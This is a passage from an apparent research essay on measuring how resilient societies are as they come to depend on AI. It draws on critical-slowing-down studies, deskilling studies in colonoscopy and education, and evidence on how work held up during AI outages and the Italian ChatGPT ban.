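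The timing of the trust surveys is also a problem. They ran from 2017 to 2021, so some answers may date from after the pandemic began, and a government may have earned trust by handling it well. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this problem by using survey answers from 2002 to 2018. It found lower COVID-19 mortality where people had been more trusting before the pandemic.

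Because one of their 28 measures might have looked good by chance, Bollyky and colleagues used a much stricter test of statistical significance. Researchers also had reason to expect trust to matter, since surveys during Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had already linked trust in government to following health advice. Trust is therefore a better candidate than an indicator found by searching the data afterwards. A government should still hesitate to use trust as a proxy for resilience to a shock such as a banking failure, for which no comparable test exists.

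### A framework for AI, tried on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues adapted this approach to AI. Their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework sorts indicators into three groups. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* covers the resources for responding immediately after a shock, and *adaptive capacity* covers longer-term policies for reducing the risk or adjusting to it. The first version deals with people using AI to carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

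Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia with public data. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, placed the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD group of mostly rich countries. Many of the health entries relied on the Global Health Security Index, so the doubts about what that index predicts also apply to this part of the assessment.

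The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected comparable figures for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which did not provide a baseline because a country can rank fifth in the world and still be unable to cope with an attack if the others are even worse prepared. Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt an overall score and limited their conclusions to areas where Australia might improve, such as medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce.

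Gandhi and colleagues also considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. This would have separated vulnerability neatly from coping capacity. Suppose an attack would cause 1,000 deaths without any response and 300 with the hospitals and emergency services a country has. The vulnerability would be 1,000 deaths, and the response would prevent 700. But countries do respond to attacks, so nobody can observe the first figure. They called the definition "analytically precise" but judged it too difficult to apply. They accepted some overlap between their categories in order to use indicators they could look up.

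That was sensible for a first trial, but it leaves a gap. Measuring how much resilience a society has lost because of AI also requires an estimate of how resilient it would have been without AI, which a list of present conditions does not contain. The framework counts AI tools for cyber defence as adaptive capacity, but Gandhi and colleagues leave over-reliance on AI and loss of skill for future versions. A country that handed its cyber defence to a single AI provider could therefore be credited for the tools without being marked down for depending on that provider.

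### Infrastructure that depends on AI

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky focus on this dependence. They argue that AI is becoming essential for managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, while investment flows to a handful of private companies. As AI displaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene during a failure or to reverse course afterwards. A failed AI model at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, but a failed control system at a utility could cut off electricity or water.

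Pendleton and colleagues also point out that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator uses AI to decide the order in which to reconnect power lines after a blackout. The data centre keeps two days of generator fuel because its managers assume the grid will be back by then. The grid operator assumes the AI will be available throughout the repairs. An inspector who read only one of the plans would think it sound, but together they fail if the repairs take three days.

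They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities started connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think fixing problems will become much harder and more expensive once AI is built into critical systems. If so, the best time to record how infrastructure works without AI is now, while some of it still runs that way.

### What to record

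A practical record would list essential functions and describe how each one depends on AI. Governments do not have to start from nothing. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* notes, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has already identified 55 national critical functions. For each function, the responsible body could record which AI provider and data centre it uses, how much work staff completed in the last test without AI, and how long they took to restore the service by hand. The entries for an imaginary region might look like this:

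| Function | AI provider | Data centre | Output by hand in last test | Time to restore by hand | Longest tolerable interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch | Company A | North | 70% of calls | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Water treatment | Company B | North | 100% of supply | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Benefit payments | Company A | South | Never tested | Unknown | 7 days |

If Company A failed, the region would lose AI for ambulance dispatch and benefit payments. If the northern data centre failed, the region would lose AI for ambulance dispatch and water treatment, even though these services use different companies. The water utility could manage without AI, but ambulance dispatchers would take fifteen minutes too long to start working by hand and would then handle only 70% of calls. Nobody knows what would happen to benefit payments, and officials should assume there is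 no manual alternative until someone has tested one.

These are predictions about particular functions, and a drill can show that they are wrong, which is a major advantage over a national score. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky similarly argues for mapping and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible, to learn how they could break before they fail.

The table leaves out several things that a real record should include. Staff who can run a service by hand for a day may be exhausted after a week, so the record should state how long each test lasted. It should also show whether two services are counting on the same retired employees. Some tests should leave the AI running but have it give wrong answers. An agency that makes its first entries before it adopts AI can compare later results with them.

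### The case against measuring resilience

Levine thinks it is a mistake to search for a measure of resilience. Writing about aid to people at risk of famine, conflict and disaster, he argues that resilience is not a single thing with fixed components. What helps one family through a drought may be useless to another in a war. A score that adds up assets, education and social ties implies that more of one makes up for a lack of another, and that every improvement helps.

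Levine gives the example of people on a flood plain behind a half-finished dam. Building three-quarters of the dam would raise a score that counted bricks, but the people would still be flooded. Organisations that are scored also have a reason to improve whatever is easiest. Levine cites Stafford Hospital in England, where managers concentrated on meeting performance targets while basic care was neglected. Up to an estimated 1,000 people died as a result between 2005 and 2008.

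Quinlan and colleagues share some of these worries but do not reject measurement. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond measure?*, they warn that reducing resilience to one unit can block a deeper understanding of how a system works, and that managers may manage what is easy to measure. They want measures based on theory, and they ask "for whom?" and "for what purpose?" as well as "resilience of what to what?"

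The best reply is to drop the single score and keep the separate measurements. The table of AI-dependent functions has no total, so a good result for water treatment cannot cancel out a bad one for ambulances. A three-quarters-finished dam would fail a test of whether it can hold back a flood of a stated height.

Levine's own paper supports this reply. He accepts that engineers and banks can usefully measure the resilience of technical systems when the function is clear, a few variables describe the system, someone manages it, and the hazards are known. Ambulance dispatch comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a whole society does not. He also praises the household economy approach, which aid workers have used for over twenty years to estimate whether families could still meet their basic needs after a shock such as a price rise. Levine denies that this measures resilience, because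 it leaves out so much that matters to people. But it estimates whether a specific group could maintain a specific function under a specific shock, so the disagreement is partly about what "resilience" means. His conclusion that nobody can say in advance how resilient people are therefore seems too strong.

The reply works less well against the problem of targets, because managers who know that inspectors will test ambulance dispatch may neglect everything else. Unannounced drills that vary the function tested and the type of failure would make such neglect harder, but they would also cost more and disrupt real services.

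It does not solve the problem Chicago had in 1995 either, because a record can include only features somebody has thought of. Asking the people who do the work would help, since an ambulance dispatcher, for example, may know that the night shift keeps a paper map in a drawer and that the only person who could use it has left.

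## What recovery from small disturbances shows

Watching how a system behaves, unlike listing its features, doesn't require knowing in advance which features matter. Even in a calm period, a hospital's response to each bad flu week shows a little of its resilience. If the hospital takes longer to recover from this year's bad flu weeks than it did from similar ones five years ago, something about it has probably changed, even if no inspector can identify what.

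Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, where a little more stress would shift them abruptly into a different state. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and ecologists and physicists have built a statistical method on it.

### Why recovery slows

The ball in a cup, which Thorén used to explain lost resilience, also explains the slowing. In a steep cup, a nudged ball rolls back to the bottom quickly. As the cup gets shallower, its sides flatten and the ball takes longer to return. An observer can time this return without seeing the cup.

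The usual mathematical version is the first-order autoregressive model. Let *x*ₜ be a system's distance from normal in week *t*, and let *ε*ₜ be the new random disturbance that week. Then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = e⁻ʳ *x*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

where *r* is the recovery rate. Suppose a flu week leaves a hospital with 100 more patients waiting than usual. If *r* is 0.5, 61 of them are still waiting a week later and 14 after four weeks. If *r* is 0.1, the figures are 90 and 67.

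Observers can seldom follow a single disturbance like this, because the next one arrives before the first has faded. But slow recovery also affects ordinary fluctuations in two ways. One is that it raises the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each week's value and the next week's. In the model, this correlation equals e⁻ʳ, the share of one week's gap that remains the next week.

The other trace is the variance, which grows because old disturbances pile up under new ones. If the new disturbances have variance *σ*², the total variance *V* settles where *V* = e⁻²ʳ*V* + *σ*², which gives

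*V* = *σ*² / (1 − e⁻²ʳ)

| Recovery rate per week | Autocorrelation | Variance, if *σ*² = 1 | Weeks for half of a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.52 | 6.9 |

When the recovery rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the variance rises about 3.5-fold even if the disturbances stay the same size. The variance would rise just as much if the recovery rate stayed at 0.5 and the variance of the disturbances rose 3.5-fold, but the autocorrelation would then stay at 0.61. Analysts therefore prefer to see both variance and autocorrelation rise. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, warns that growing noise alone can produce a steady upward trend in variance, and that the strength of the trend does not indicate how far away the tipping point is.

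Slower recovery from small disturbances matters because, close to one common kind of tipping point, it goes together with a lower tolerance of large ones. The simplest equation with such a point is

d*x*/d*t* = *m* − *x*²

where *m* is a safety margin that stress wears down. The system rests at *x* = √*m*, and it returns there after any push that leaves it above −√*m*. The largest push it can take is therefore 2√*m*. Its recovery rate from small pushes is also 2√*m*. When *m* falls from 1 to 0.25, both halve, and when *m* reaches zero, both vanish. For a system like this, timing small recoveries is as good as measuring the tolerance of large shocks. Whether real systems are like this is a matter for experiment.

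### Yeast populations and a lake

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, created a tipping point in laboratory populations of yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so each one benefits from sugar its neighbours have digested. Cells at intermediate densities grow about 40% faster than cells in a sparse population. Every day the researchers transferred a small fraction of each population into fresh food and left the rest behind. A dilution factor of 750 means that one cell in 750 was transferred, so a higher factor works like a higher death rate. Over a wide range of factors, dense populations persisted and sparse ones died out, but beyond about 1,600 every population collapsed.

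The researchers repeated this at eight dilution factors and from many starting densities, so they knew where the tipping point was and how far a population could shrink and still recover. Nobody knows either of these things about a society. They then tracked the fluctuations of at least 46 replicate populations for five days. Nearer the tipping point, the fluctuations grew more than fourfold relative to average density. The autocorrelation time, roughly how long a fluctuation lasts, rose from under two days to more than a week.

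Dai and colleagues also applied a real shock by adding salt to the food for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, and those at higher ones died out. All had been stable before the shock, so the experiment directly shows that a population can lose resilience while still appearing stable.

However, some populations were already too fragile to survive the salt before the warning signs became clear. The populations that received salt were at dilution factors from 250 to 825, but the fluctuations began to grow substantially only at around 1,000, and the autocorrelation time rose markedly only above 1,200.

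Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried the method on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, their predators. The researchers added 42 more bass in three batches during 2008 and 2009. The bass bred, the small fish dwindled, and by August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass had dominated all along. Meanwhile, the researchers measured chlorophyll, a gauge of algae, in both lakes.

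In the summer of 2009, more than a year before the change was complete, chlorophyll in the altered lake fluctuated much more than in its neighbour. The autocorrelation of chlorophyll in the altered lake was close to one for about five weeks. The neighbouring lake had the same weather and showed no such pattern, so the weather is an unlikely explanation.

Carpenter and colleagues say they created ideal conditions for detection. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it often, and knew which lake to watch. The signals appeared while the transition was under way, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* adds that such a warning system needs intense, continuous monitoring of a lake's chemistry and living things.

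### Eight centuries of tree-felling

The best-known attempt to find critical slowing down in societies is *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021). Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues counted the trees that people in the south-western United States felled for building each year between about AD 500 and 1300, using tree rings in wood from archaeological sites to date the felling to the exact year. Construction collapsed five times in that period, and most of the collapses coincided with changes in architecture, pottery and settlement.

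The researchers theorize that people gradually lost faith in the established way of life. On this theory, when a society's hold on its members is weaker, unrest after a failed harvest lasts longer, so building also takes longer to return to normal. The researchers removed slow trends from the counts, calculated the autocorrelation over a sliding window of 60 years (20 years for the two shortest periods), and tested whether it rose as each collapse approached.

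It rose before four of the five collapses. Based on a comparison with randomised series that had the same rhythms, the estimated probability of getting such a set of rises by chance was 0.0038. Climate did not explain the pattern well, since harvests had failed just as badly in years without a collapse. The exception was the last collapse, which began in the 1270s and ended with every remaining farmer leaving the Four Corners region. It coincided with a severe climatic downturn, and there was no clear slowing beforehand.

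Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that tree-felling is not a straightforward indicator of what people thought of their society. A bigger problem is that every period they examined ended in a collapse, so their data can show how often a warning came before a collapse, but not how often a warning appeared and no collapse followed.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) uses records of more than 2,500 buildings to compare two parts of the same region in the thirteenth century. The entire population left Mesa Verde. The change at Zuni was milder, as people stayed and moved within a generation from scattered hamlets into large planned towns. Settlement sizes became more variable before both events, so that measure alone could not have shown which population was about to leave. The size of public buildings became more variable only at Mesa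 Verde, possibly because its religious and political institutions were fragmenting. The records were too coarse to calculate autocorrelation, so they test at most the variance half of the method.

### Choosing the collapses afterwards

Studying only systems that collapsed can make chance collapses look like the result of a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed this in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* by simulating populations under constant conditions, so that none approached a tipping point. Unlucky runs of births and deaths still wiped out 266 of them. Before these crashes, variance and autocorrelation, which are used as warning signs of a tipping point, tended to rise more than they did across the simulations in general.

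A population can reach extinction by chance only if it takes many steps in the same direction, and a run of such steps looks like slow recovery. Before the run began, the population was as safe as it had ever been, so a forecaster who warned of extinction at that point would have been right only by luck. A follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found that any unusually large fluctuation can mislead in the same way, even if the population then recovers.

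Scheffer and colleagues' low probability does not remove this worry, because their randomised series show how rarely such trends arise in general, but the relevant comparison is with societies that collapsed by bad luck. They left the collapses themselves out of the analysis, but Boettiger and Hastings also stopped their data before each crash and still found the bias. A method that fitted an explicit model of an approaching tipping point gave no false alarms on the 266 crashes, though Boettiger and Hastings do not think it is immune to the bias.

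In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.67 million attempts at mathematics exercises by 9,401 students and found signs of slowing in 88.2% of students before they stopped practising. Here too, the signs can help a teacher predict who will stop only if they are much rarer among students who carry on.

### Quick recovery in a fragile system

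Even a perfect measurement of recovery from small disturbances may say little about large ones. Suppose a hospital's backlog *x* shrinks according to

d*x*/d*t* = −*r* *x* (1 − *x*/*w*)

The hospital can clear a backlog smaller than *w*. Once a backlog exceeds *w*, exhausted staff quit faster than the hospital can replace them, and the queue grows by itself. In the cup, *r* is the steepness near the bottom and *w* is the width. Either can change in the equation without changing the other.

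Suppose two hospitals both have *r* = 0.5, but one has *w* = 600 patients and the other has *w* = 200. After a flu week that adds 20 patients, the first initially clears its backlog at a rate of 0.48 a week and the second at 0.45, a difference nobody would notice. After a storm that adds 300, the first hospital recovers and the second doesn't.

In *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) distinguish local measures, such as the recovery rate, from nonlocal measures, which describe the response to large shocks. This is roughly Holling's distinction between engineering and ecological resilience. One nonlocal measure, the *minimal critical shock*, is the smallest disturbance that could send the system into another state (*w* in the example). Another, *basin stability*, is the probability that the system returns after a disturbance drawn from a stated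 range, much like the weighted score for Aston and Denby. Morr and colleagues warn that local measures can overlook significant losses of resilience. A government would want the nonlocal measures, but calculating them requires a model of how the system behaves far from normal.

The two kinds of measure can even move in opposite directions. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, returned to the yeast and stressed it in two ways, by raising the dilution factor and by cutting the sugar. Both reduced the population's tolerance of large losses, but for the same reduction, recovery from small disturbances slowed less when the sugar was cut, so the warning was weaker. In a simulation, they lowered the dilution factor and the density the environment could support together. Under some combinations, the population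 moved closer to its tipping point while recovering faster from small disturbances.

AI could plausibly do this to a hospital. Suppose an AI scheduling system helps staff clear ordinary backlogs faster, which raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.7, and managers use the savings to cut posts, which lowers *w* from 600 to 200. Autocorrelation falls from 0.61 to 0.50 and variance falls by about 16%. An analyst who relied on critical slowing down would conclude that AI had made the hospital more resilient, although it can now survive a backlog only a third as large as before.

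### Changes that give no warning

Some collapses happen without any slowing beforehand, so better data would not reveal it. A large enough shock can cause a system to collapse even when it is far from its tipping point, and so can a run of bad luck, as in Boettiger and Hastings's simulation. Conditions can also change too fast for a system that could have adjusted to the same change made slowly. The theory of critical slowing down assumes that stress builds slowly relative to the system's recovery time. Carpenter and colleagues list overly fast change and large measurement errors among the circumstances in which warnings may fail.

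### Ten beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) tested the method under conditions closer to everyday monitoring, using temperature records from ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. A probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Bees hold their hive near 35 °C in summer, so temperature should reflect the colony's condition. Beekeepers had treated five colonies against a parasitic mite and left five untreated. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the untreated ones collapsed.

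The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated colonies that collapsed from colonies that survived, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Indicator | Score with daily averages | Score with readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

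Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the failing hives, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy ones too. The best indicator was a simple drop in average temperature, and even that predicted collapse poorly. With daily data and a threshold chosen to suit these same hives, it signaled collapse in all six colonies that survived and in only two of the four that collapsed. With the 20-minute readings, it signaled collapse in all ten.

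With only ten colonies, an indicator with no value would often score anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so the scores cannot distinguish a useless indicator from a mediocre one. The simulations in the same paper are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the ten hives. In a model colony with a real tipping point, variance and autocorrelation did rise. But the trend became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, or over four years, and mites and the virus they carry can destroy a colony in one or two.

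Proverbio and colleagues give several reasons for the poor results. In their models, a colony shrinks steadily as it approaches its tipping point, so its size is a better warning sign than its fluctuations. Temperature was also an imperfect proxy for size. In at least four hives, the temperature held steady for weeks while the number of bees fell, much as Burley's waiting times held steady while its spare capacity disappeared.

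### What the method would need from a society adopting AI

None of these studies concerns AI. Such work seems to be at an early stage even for science, a well-documented institution. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) argues that rising counts of papers and researchers may be hiding a loss of resilience in science. He calls for early-warning indicators, which he says "do not yet exist and must be constructed and validated, not assumed".

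To apply the method to AI, an analyst would first need a time series that tracks the right function. Daily figures on how fast a hospital clears its backlog while using AI would show almost nothing about its capacity to work without AI. A short AI outage is a more informative small disturbance because staff have to recover without the AI.

The series would also have to be long. By a standard approximation, an analyst needs about 40 weekly observations before a change and 40 after it to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.61 from one of 0.90. Detecting a smaller rise, from 0.61 to 0.70, takes more than 500 on each side, or about ten years before the change and ten after. Measuring more often helps only up to a point, because if a backlog takes weeks to clear, hourly readings mostly add detail about the same few recoveries.

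Finally, everything except the slow loss of resilience would have to stay roughly the same, which rapid AI adoption makes very unlikely. If a hospital changes its AI system every six months, it has only 26 weekly observations under each one. With so few, the estimate of a true autocorrelation of 0.61 could easily fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, a range that covers both the quick and the slow recovery in the first table. Pooling several systems would give more data, but each new system may change how quickly staff clear a backlog, which disturbances reach them and what counts as normal. Any of these changes could raise autocorrelation. Adoption may also outpace the slow build-up of stress that the theory assumes, and then there might be no slowing of recovery to detect.

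The method is easier to test on hospitals or call centres than on whole countries, because there are many hospitals and call centres, and some will fail while others don't. An analyst could then count false alarms, which matter a great deal when real danger is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospitals are close to a tipping point, and the method flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It raises 114 alarms, of which 16 are correct. A one-in-seven chance that an alarm is correct is enough to justify running a drill at a hospital, but not closing it or banning its AI.

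## What happens when AI is taken away

The most direct way to find out what people can still do without AI is to take it away and measure their work. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark, predicts that the loss of skills to AI "will be visible only in hindsight". Withdrawal evidence, which measures how people perform when they lose access to AI, can reveal some of that loss sooner. Losing access to AI is also one kind of shock, and each withdrawal is a small, real instance of it.

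### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare how the same doctors worked without it before and after they got used to it.

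The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
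| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Lost skill alone does not easily explain the last row. Detection was lower even with AI than it had been before anyone used it, although that difference could be chance. AI may have made the doctors less careful whether or not they were using it, and only partly made up for this when they were. Or something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection throughout the second period.

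In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier workload, rather than AI, might explain the result. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But the centres had room for the extra patients because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by less than that. Many of the extra patients came off a waiting list, and they may also have differed from earlier patients in ways nobody recorded.

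The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They also warn of regression to the mean, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes. Detection fell by 8 and 12 points at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Regression could explain why detection fell most at the best centres, but it less easily explains why the average of all four fell. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, about as often as before, though these are so rare that a moderate decline could have escaped notice.

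In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors were reallocating their skills. A doctor who trusts AI to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on bringing the whole bowel wall into view. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities they would need without AI. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

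### Does the loss last?

Whether the Polish doctors had lost a skill or only relaxed their attention matters a great deal for resilience. A doctor who has stopped concentrating could presumably recover within days of an AI failure, but one who no longer recognises an adenoma would need retraining.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The study recorded how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm wide in a total of 5,013 colonoscopies.

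| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five points, so the study could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the Polish one.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that deskilling may fade once AI is gone. If so, a hospital that lost its AI for a month might do worst in the first week.

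However, the Norwegian result has other possible explanations. On average, the less experienced doctors' final colonoscopies came 17 months after their first, and growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but over three years doctors could also have improved for other reasons.

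### Skills that students never gained

Unlike veteran doctors, who learned their skills long before AI arrived, students are still acquiring theirs. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues let school students practise with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Students with ordinary access scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. The students had used GPT-4 for only four 90-minute sessions, according to *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), which uses this result in a model of skill loss. A tutor version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the exam deficit.

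Suppose students without AI average 50 marks in both practice and the exam. The group with ordinary access to AI would then average 74 in practice and 41.5 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would wrongly expect the group with AI to do better in the exam.

The 17% gap probably reflects things the students failed to learn rather than things they forgot, because Bastani and colleagues compared them with students who had never had GPT-4. Park and colleagues, however, treat it as a decline in capability. A refresher course may bring back a skill that staff once had, but it will do much less for staff who never had it. A hospital that tests only its senior doctors will not find out that its junior doctors lack the skill.

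### Measuring the same work both ways

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of practice with the AI off. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) similarly proposes that workplaces give less experienced workers occasional tasks without AI, arguing that these can show whether AI is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill.

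Measuring work with and without AI on a single date shows only the gap between them, which can grow even if staff lose no skill. Suppose a claims office processes 80 files a day without AI and 120 with it. Two years later, with a better AI system, it processes 160 with AI and still 80 without. The gap has doubled from 40 files to 80 because the AI improved, not because the staff got worse. Only a comparison with earlier unaided work shows whether fallback capacity has shrunk, as with the radiology team and its scans, so the office needs a measurement from before it adopted AI.

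Testing doctors on AI-free days also takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 AI-free colonoscopies in each period, and about 3,400 for a fall half that size. AI-free days may also harm patients if AI helps doctors find more adenomas. Hospitals could test doctors on recorded cases instead, but this would not test how well they steer the camera.

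### Italy without ChatGPT

People can prepare for a test they know is coming. In 2023 Italy abruptly banned ChatGPT for four weeks, which let researchers study an unplanned loss of access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the work of Italian software developers in the four days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four days after it began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though less experienced developers did somewhat better without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. It used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to compare developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%.

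The length of the window could explain the disagreement. Programmers design, write, test and revise over weeks, so much of what they publish in the first four days of a ban is work they began before it.

Both results describe an earlier stage of AI use. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the ban began, and developers mainly asked it questions. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that at the time only completed blocks of code. Today's AI agents write and test whole programs.

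The 6.4% is also an average over developers who used ChatGPT and developers who did not. If only a fifth of the Italians used it, the loss among users would have been about 32%. If nine-tenths had used it and each had relied on it just as much, the average loss would have been about 29%. A small average effect can therefore grow large as a technology spreads, even if no individual becomes more dependent on it.

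### Four days without language models

Counts of output do not show how people cope without AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to work without the models for four days and keep a diary.

Participants postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted rougher writing. They had come to feel that asking other people for help was an imposition, but without AI some did ask, and two found people more helpful than the models. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

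The study had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. Its participants also knew when they would get AI back, so putting work off was a sensible way to cope. Counting every unfinished task would overstate the harm of such a short interruption, while counting only urgent tasks might show no harm. In an outage of unknown length, people could not safely put work off.

### Trading bots and their programmers

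In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) assembled a registry of 5,868 failures of AI services and related infrastructure in 2025 and 2026. Wu then examined what happened on Ethereum during AI outages. Ethereum is a public blockchain where automated programs, or bots, compete to profit from price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records both the bots' trades and the release of new bots, so Wu could examine an outage's effects on trading and programming separately.

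Across all hours with an AI outage, bots that exploit price differences traded almost as much as usual, making 0.99 times their normal number of trades (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.02). But on the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing new trading bots fell to 0.67 of its usual level. It was 0.66 two days later and had recovered by the third day. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. The same operators kept releasing other kinds of programs at roughly their usual rate.

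Trading bots have to react within milliseconds, and a call to a language model takes seconds, so finished bots trade without one. Their programmers, however, seem to rely on AI to write the next version. A regulator who looked only at trades would conclude that this market could do without AI. An AI outage would affect trading only if it lasted long enough for the existing bots to become obsolete.

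During AI outages, liquidations ran at between about a fifth and a half of their usual rate. In a liquidation, a bot repays part of a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral. Wu could not establish why there were fewer during outages. The timing may be a coincidence, because liquidations come in bursts when prices move.

### When nothing seems to happen

If output holds steady during an AI outage, people may be able to do the work themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents, whose AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, according to Liu and colleagues. Wu reports that agents who had used the assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They seem to have learned from it, so AI can increase fallback capacity as well as reduce it.

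But steady output can have other causes, and they have different implications for a longer or wider outage.

| Why output held steady | How to check | What to expect if the outage is longer or wider |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can do the work unaided | Test them without AI | Output holds unless staff become exhausted |
| Staff switched to another AI provider | Look at their use of other services | Output falls if the providers fail together |
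| Staff finished work already under way and postponed the rest | Count unfinished and postponed tasks | Output falls later |
| Nobody uses AI for the live task | Trace where the work depends on AI | Output holds until something needs updating |

The study may also have been too small to detect a real effect. A confidence interval gives the largest loss consistent with the data. That loss is 4% for the trading bots, which is much more reassuring than the figure for the experienced Norwegian doctors, about five percentage points out of 28.

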